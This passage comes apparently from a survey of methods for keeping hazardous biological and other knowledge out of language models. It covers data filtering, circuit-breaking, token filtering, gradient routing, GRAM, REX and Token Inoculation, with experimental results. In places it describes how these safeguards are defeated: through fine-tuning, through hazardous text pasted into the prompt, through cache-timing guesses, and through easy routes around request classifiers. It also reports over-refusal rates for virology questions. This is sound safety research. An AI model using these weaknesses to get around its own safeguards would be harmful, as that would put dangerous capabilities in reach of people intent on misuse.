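The guess has to match exactly from the first token, so recovering an unknown document would be difficult. Confirming a single detail is easier. An employee who knew the standard wording of budget memos could try several figures for Heron, though this would work only if the system could detect a match that ended at the figure. A provider can keep outsiders from doing this by giving each organisation its own cache, but colleagues would still share one.

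Separate caches for each set of permissions would prevent this among colleagues too, but each additional cache on Claude Fable 5.2 would cost another $8 an hour for the 500,000-token collection priced earlier.

Users with different permissions can sometimes share a cache without receiving documents they aren't allowed to read, if the documents are in the right order. In the example, the company could arrange them as D1, D2, D4, D3, D5. Bob's prompt would contain the first two, Dana's the first three, Charlie's the first four and Alice's all five. Each shorter prompt matches the start of the longer ones, so all four employees can share a cache, and Bob's prompt receives nothing from the later documents. He could still try to guess their contents from response times. The arrangement also works only if each person can read everything the previous person can. If Dana could read D5 but still not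 D3, no order would let all four employees share everything they have in common.

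## Keeping hazardous knowledge out of reach

Permission checks protect a document only while its owner controls the software that fetches it. A developer that releases a model's weights gives up that control, and relearning tests suggest that knowledge suppressed after training can quickly return. Developers can instead keep hazardous material out of the training data, or train it into a part of the network that they remove before release. Both approaches make a model harder to misuse, but it can still use a hazardous fact it never learned if someone supplies the text.

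### Filtering the training data

Data filtering removes chosen material from a model's pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested it on biology that could help someone build a weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, including this material in the data for some models and filtering it out for others.

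The filter has two stages. Software first checks each document against a list of terms. A language model compiled this list from the 24,453 documents in the biology collection that accompanies WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data. The rest go to a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, that selects the ones to remove. More than 90% of documents never reach the classifier, so filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

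The strong version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the term list caught, which was 8.42% of documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a final phase with more specialised text. A weaker version used the classifier in the final phase only, and removed 4.96% of documents there. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little.

The researchers also had to correct a flaw in the test. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so a model can do well without knowing any biology. They made one version without the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, the model never saw the options together. It assigned a probability to each answer on its own, and the researchers compared those probabilities. The models trained on filtered data scored at the level of chance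 on the second version, with no apparent loss on general tests.

These models were weak to begin with, because the researchers trained the unfiltered one only until it reached 50% on the original test. WMDP also covers only related knowledge, so a low score doesn't measure how much real danger the filter removed.

#### Resistance to further training

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens from the WMDP collection. The filtering remained effective throughout, whereas earlier safeguards added after training had generally failed within a few hundred steps. Ordinary training on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid a safeguard the researchers had added to an unfiltered model.

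Filtering is a modest barrier in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing it would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be harder to obtain than the computing. They note that creating the WMDP collections and tests cost more than $200,000, although this includes writing the questions. They also note that truly dangerous material may be harder to assemble than a research substitute.

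In their own experiment, Maiwald and colleagues filtered out data that is easy to get. They trained protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, with and without proteins from viruses. The filter had more effect on larger models. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the unfiltered ones improved by 0.196 at ranking the effects of mutations in viral proteins, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, while the filtered ones improved by only 0.071. On other proteins, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones.

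Training on the removed sequences restored the lost performance. The cost rose with model size, but even the largest model needed only about $80 of computing. For open-weight models, filtering therefore protects mainly against people who lack the removed data. It is less effective for protein models, because their data comes from public databases.

### Hazardous text in the context window

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a filtered model could use knowledge it had never learned. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the context window. Filtering had kept the facts out of the weights, but the models could still read and use them in context.

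#### Circuit-breaking

Circuit-breaking, a method from 2024, interferes with the reading itself. It trains adapters at several layers of a finished model. If h_θ(x) is the model's internal representation of a text x, and h_θ₀(x) is the original model's, the loss is roughly

E_R ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖ + λ E_F max(0, cos(h_θ(x), h_θ₀(x))),

where E_R and E_F are averages over harmless and hazardous text, and λ sets the balance. The first term keeps the representation of harmless text where it was. In the second, cos measures how closely the new and original representations point in the same direction, and the term reaches zero once they are at right angles. Whereas RMU pushes hazardous text towards a random direction, circuit-breaking only pushes it away from the original one.

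Circuit-breaking changes how the model processes hazardous text, including text in the prompt. Filtered models with circuit-breaking largely failed the open-book questions even though the abstract contained the answer. Filtering and circuit-breaking together also worked well against other attacks, such as prompts with many solved examples.

No combination of defences withstood both further training and text supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained a model on the WMDP collection and then gave it the abstracts, it could answer questions about the hazardous material. This is a serious weakness for an open-weight model, since anyone able to retrain it can easily supply the text too.

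#### Open-weight and hosted models

The open-book result reveals a gap in protection for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can connect it to a search tool. However, O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the text could read it without the model, so the model adds less. Their test can't measure how much less, because each question needed only one abstract, but a person attempting something dangerous might want help understanding a difficult paper or reconciling several.

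The same result could be useful for a hosted model. Hazardous knowledge often has legitimate uses, such as in vaccine research, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep it in a document store that only trusted users can search. If the Heron memo were a dangerous laboratory protocol, the model's weights would not contain it. Software would fetch the memo only for a vetted biosecurity researcher, using the same kind of permission check that companies apply to their files.

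This arrangement doesn't stop an ordinary user from pasting in hazardous text found elsewhere. Circuit-breaking would help, but it would also prevent the model from reading the store for vetted users. Since circuit-breaking consists of adapters, a provider could perhaps detach them for those users, though O'Brien and colleagues did not test this.

### Filtering individual tokens

Removing a whole document because of one passage wastes the rest of it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only the relevant tokens. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers used medicine as a substitute and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

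A classifier marks the medical tokens in the training text. Loss masking, the milder method, lets the model read these tokens but doesn't train it to predict them, much as Co-LMLM's training leaves marked facts out of the loss. Token removal, the stricter method, also replaces each marked token with a blank placeholder, so the model never reads it. This breaks up the surrounding sentence but leaves the model less to learn from.

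Token filtering preserved more knowledge of biology than document filtering for the same loss of medical knowledge. It also became more effective as the models grew. With token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and did at most slightly worse in biology.

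Restoring medical knowledge to the largest model took 13 times as much text after token removal as after RMU, three times as much after loss masking, and only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues, however, found that document filtering had a more than tenfold advantage over methods applied after training, so its durability evidently varies with the model, the filter and how researchers test it.

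### Gradient routing

All these filters depend on labels, which are never perfect. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier can find 98% of the hazardous documents, but at that setting only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. A stricter threshold for flagging would remove less harmless text but let more hazardous text through.

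Gradient routing avoids some of this trade-off by training on all the data. The developer directs what the model learns from hazardous text into a reserved part of the network and deletes that part after training.

#### Selective gradient masking

In the version that Shilov and colleagues developed, selective gradient masking, the training rule depends on a text's label.

| Label | Weights used to read the text | Weights that change |
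|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | All | Reserved weights only |
| Harmless | All except the reserved weights | General weights only |
| None | All | All |

For a hazardous text, the algorithm calculates the gradient for every weight, then sets the gradients of the general weights to zero, so only the reserved weights learn from the text. For a harmless text, it switches the reserved weights off, which trains the rest of the network to work without them. Texts that the classifier cannot classify with confidence get no label and train the whole network. After training, the developer sets all the reserved weights to zero.

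Some of the unlabelled texts are hazardous and can change the general weights. But once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, they tend to respond most strongly to hazardous text, so they store much of the knowledge in it even when it has no label. Shilov and colleagues call this absorption. They tested it in a small model trained on English and Spanish children's stories, with Spanish as the hazardous subject. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish had no label. After the reserved weights were deleted, the model performed about as well in Spanish as a standard model trained on 965,000 tokens of it would, which is less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. This percentage was smaller in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million weights.

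In a more realistic test, they removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer for biology. At any given level of general knowledge, the model retained less biology than models trained on filtered data. Relearning the biology took 350 steps of further training, the same as after a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. After RMU, relearning took only 50 steps. The method needed about 5% more computation to reach the same level of general knowledge.

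#### GRAM

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several subjects, so that a provider can decide which ones each user's model includes. Their method, GRAM, keeps the large feed-forward block in each layer and adds a small module for each subject. The layer's output is

h_out = ∑ᵢ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in),

where h_in is the input, E₁ is the large shared block and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each mᵢ is 1 if block i is on and 0 if it is off, and m₁ is always 1.

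When a batch of training text is about virology, for example, the model runs only the shared block and the virology module. The algorithm always updates that module, but it updates the shared weights only with a set probability, 50% in the main experiment. It doesn't update modules that are off. On general text, it always updates the shared weights, and one time in five it also switches on and updates a randomly chosen module, so that the shared weights learn to work with or without the modules.

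After training, a provider can turn the virology module on for a vetted virologist and off for everyone else. For an open-weight release, the developer can delete the module. NULLs, the design that gives millions of sources their own neurons, works similarly but targets individual documents. GRAM handles a few broad subjects and limits how much the shared weights learn from them.

Roland and colleagues measure knowledge of a subject by comparing a model with a standard one trained on all the data. If ℓ is the model's loss on the subject and ℓ₀ is the standard model's final loss, the compute ratio is

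CR = s(ℓ) / s(ℓ₀),

where s(ℓ) is the training step at which the standard model reached loss ℓ. A score of 1 means that the model is as good as the standard one. A score of 0.6 means that it is only as good as the standard one was after 60% of its training. The score should be close to 1 for subjects that the user may access and as low as possible for the others.

The main experiment used models with 800 million weights and four special subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. GRAM performed about as well as filtering on both permitted and blocked subjects. Filtering took five times as much computation because it needed five models, one without any of the subjects and one for each subject. GRAM's modules also worked in combination, so one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 possible versions of the model. Separate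 adapters, trained on top of a model that had seen only general text, did as well as GRAM when used one at a time but generally got worse when several were on.

Absorption gave GRAM a larger advantage when the researchers hid half of the labels. Its average score on blocked subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters, which had to treat unlabelled text as harmless. A score of 0.60 is still far from ignorance, though part of it probably comes from general skill with language, which helps a model predict text on any subject.

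In models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, the gap between blocked and permitted subjects widened as size increased, and GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering. The evidence is weaker for the largest models because Roland and colleagues trained only one of each kind at two and five billion weights, and the largest GRAM model had an unusually high score on the permitted subject, which they attribute to its training settings. Their test of further training used about half a million tokens per subject, roughly 600 times fewer than the test in *Deep Ignorance*. They also don't know whether later training, such as training to follow instructions, would weaken the separation.

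### Removable experts in a finished model

Gradient routing has to start with pretraining, so it can't help a developer whose model is already pretrained. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move hazardous knowledge after pretraining. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, the same type as FlexOlmo.

REX first finds the experts in each layer that hazardous text uses more than general text does. It copies eight of them as new experts and weakens the originals. Further training follows rules similar to selective gradient masking. Among the experts, hazardous text updates only the new ones, while general text uses and updates only the old ones. Extra loss terms train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts. The developer then removes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to the rest of the model.

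The table shows results for Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion weights. Chance is 25% on both tests, and MMLU measures general academic knowledge.

| Version of the model | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| New experts removed | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| New experts removed, then RMU | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| RMU only | 41.6% | 81.8% |

Removing the experts accounts for less than half of the drop on WMDP, and RMU accounts for the rest. The new experts hold much of the knowledge, since putting them back into the cleaned model raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%. But the old experts and shared layers evidently held a good deal of it too, and RMU may only have suppressed it.

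Jin and colleagues then trained the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions that excluded life-science material. The model treated only with RMU returned to 78.8%. The REX model scored 42.8% if the developer removed the new experts after this training, compared with 63.0% if they were removed beforehand.

The first order suits a developer preparing a release. Someone who downloads the released model can follow only the second, so 63.0% is the better guide to what happens when users adapt it. Both figures come from training on harmless data, and a person who trained the model on hazardous text would probably recover more.

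### Hazardous knowledge that overlaps with useful knowledge

Much of what someone would need to know to make a biological weapon is also ordinary biology. In the REX experiments, ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of MMLU's questions but accounted for 57–75% of the drop in MMLU score after biological knowledge was removed. A developer that uses one of these methods therefore has to accept a model that is less useful to doctors and biologists, or give them a different version.

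Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, argue that a hosted model should keep hazardous knowledge because it needs that knowledge to refuse accurately. They compared a model's internal representations of WMDP's biology questions with those of MMLU's virology questions. The region that held 90% of the WMDP questions also held 43% of the virology questions, so a model trained only to refuse the WMDP questions tends to refuse many of the virology questions too.

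Token Inoculation puts a special marker before each hazardous sentence during continued pretraining. During fine-tuning, the model learns to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and refuse them when it is absent. The provider never adds the marker for ordinary users. Typing it into a question doesn't help them get an answer, and in one test it slightly increased refusals.

Lee and colleagues compared the methods on a model with 14 billion weights, using questions without answer options. The last column shows how often at least one of three judging models found practical hazardous detail in the answers to WMDP questions.

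| Method | WMDP questions refused | Virology questions refused | Virology questions answered correctly | Hazardous detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.5% | 0.0% | 34.3% | 45.0% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 94.7% | 48.2% | 21.7% | 3.5% |
| RMU | 0.4% | 0.0% | 24.7% | 13.8% |
| Token Inoculation | 87.9% | 30.1% | 29.5% | 6.9% |

Token Inoculation preserved the most virology knowledge, but it still refused almost a third of the virology questions and disclosed more than ordinary refusal training did. With RMU, the model still tries to answer hazardous questions, and a wrong answer can contain useful details.

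Lee and colleagues varied the share of correct hazardous answers in the training data to test whether knowledge helps a model refuse. Across 24 runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing only the hazardous questions, with a correlation of 0.54.

This seems to conflict with Rathi and Radford's finding that token removal made models easier to train to refuse medical questions. Their filtered models refused these questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. But that task only required telling medicine from everything else, which a model can probably do by detecting that it lacks medical knowledge. The filtered models were worse at telling one branch of medicine from another. Separating dangerous virology from harmless virology is closer to this harder task, so both results can be right.

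Lee and colleagues' method leaves all the hazardous knowledge in the weights, and they limit their claims to models that the provider hosts. Someone who stole the weights could insert the marker themselves. A thief would get much less hazardous knowledge from a filtered model.

### Whether a model can rebuild missing facts

A capable model might work out a missing fact from facts the filter left in. Wei and colleagues found a similar problem in unlearned models. Filters also look for text about a subject, but a model can learn from text that isn't obviously about it. Rathi and Radford note that some training data improves an ability without containing the relevant knowledge, and that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from short phrases in English documents.

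Filtering became more effective as models grew in the experiments of Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues. This is somewhat reassuring, because filtering should have become less effective if larger models were better at filling the gaps it leaves. But the largest models in those experiments had five billion weights, and the experiments mostly measured how well a model predicts text. They didn't test whether a model could reach a missing fact through a long chain of reasoning.

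*Deep Ignorance* doesn't show whether a model can work out hazardous knowledge that was left out of its training data, because the models it tested weren't trained to follow instructions and answered only short questions. Leading models now reason at length and run their own searches. The answer probably depends on the kind of fact. A model could perhaps derive a standard calculation from general science, but it may be unable to predict the result of a particular experiment it hasn't read about.

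### What developers do now

Rathi and Radford report that most leading developers use some form of data filtering. Its effectiveness is hard to judge. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reviewed several developers' public statements and found that none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much they had removed, or how they had checked the result. More specific information is available for two biological models. Maiwald and colleagues report that Evo 2's training data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and that ESM3-open's excludes a large set of viral proteins.

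Developers that host their own models can also use request classifiers, which check each question and answer, or the model's internal numbers, for signs of misuse. They can cover hazardous text in the context window, which filtering can't. But Rathi and Radford cite easy ways around the classifiers, which also offer no protection once someone has the weights.

A provider can make exceptions for trusted users in biology or cybersecurity by relaxing the request classifier for vetted accounts, opening a restricted document store, or enabling a GRAM module. The store is the easiest to update, but the model has to find and read the right document for each question. A module lets the model draw on a whole field at once, but updating it requires more training. All three methods depend on the provider checking who each user is.

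Open-weight developers have fewer options after releasing a model, so their choices before release matter more. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion weights. The company filtered duplicates, personal information and sexual content out of the training data, and trained the model to refuse harmful requests. It says it will add filters for particular kinds of harm in future models. Beam scored 52% on a test of practical virology, compared with 21.1% for human experts.

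Reflection still rates the added risk as limited because some other open-weight models scored at least as high as Beam on the same test. If risk is judged against other available models, one developer's filter prevents little harm while equally capable unfiltered models are available, and each new release makes the next one easier to justify.
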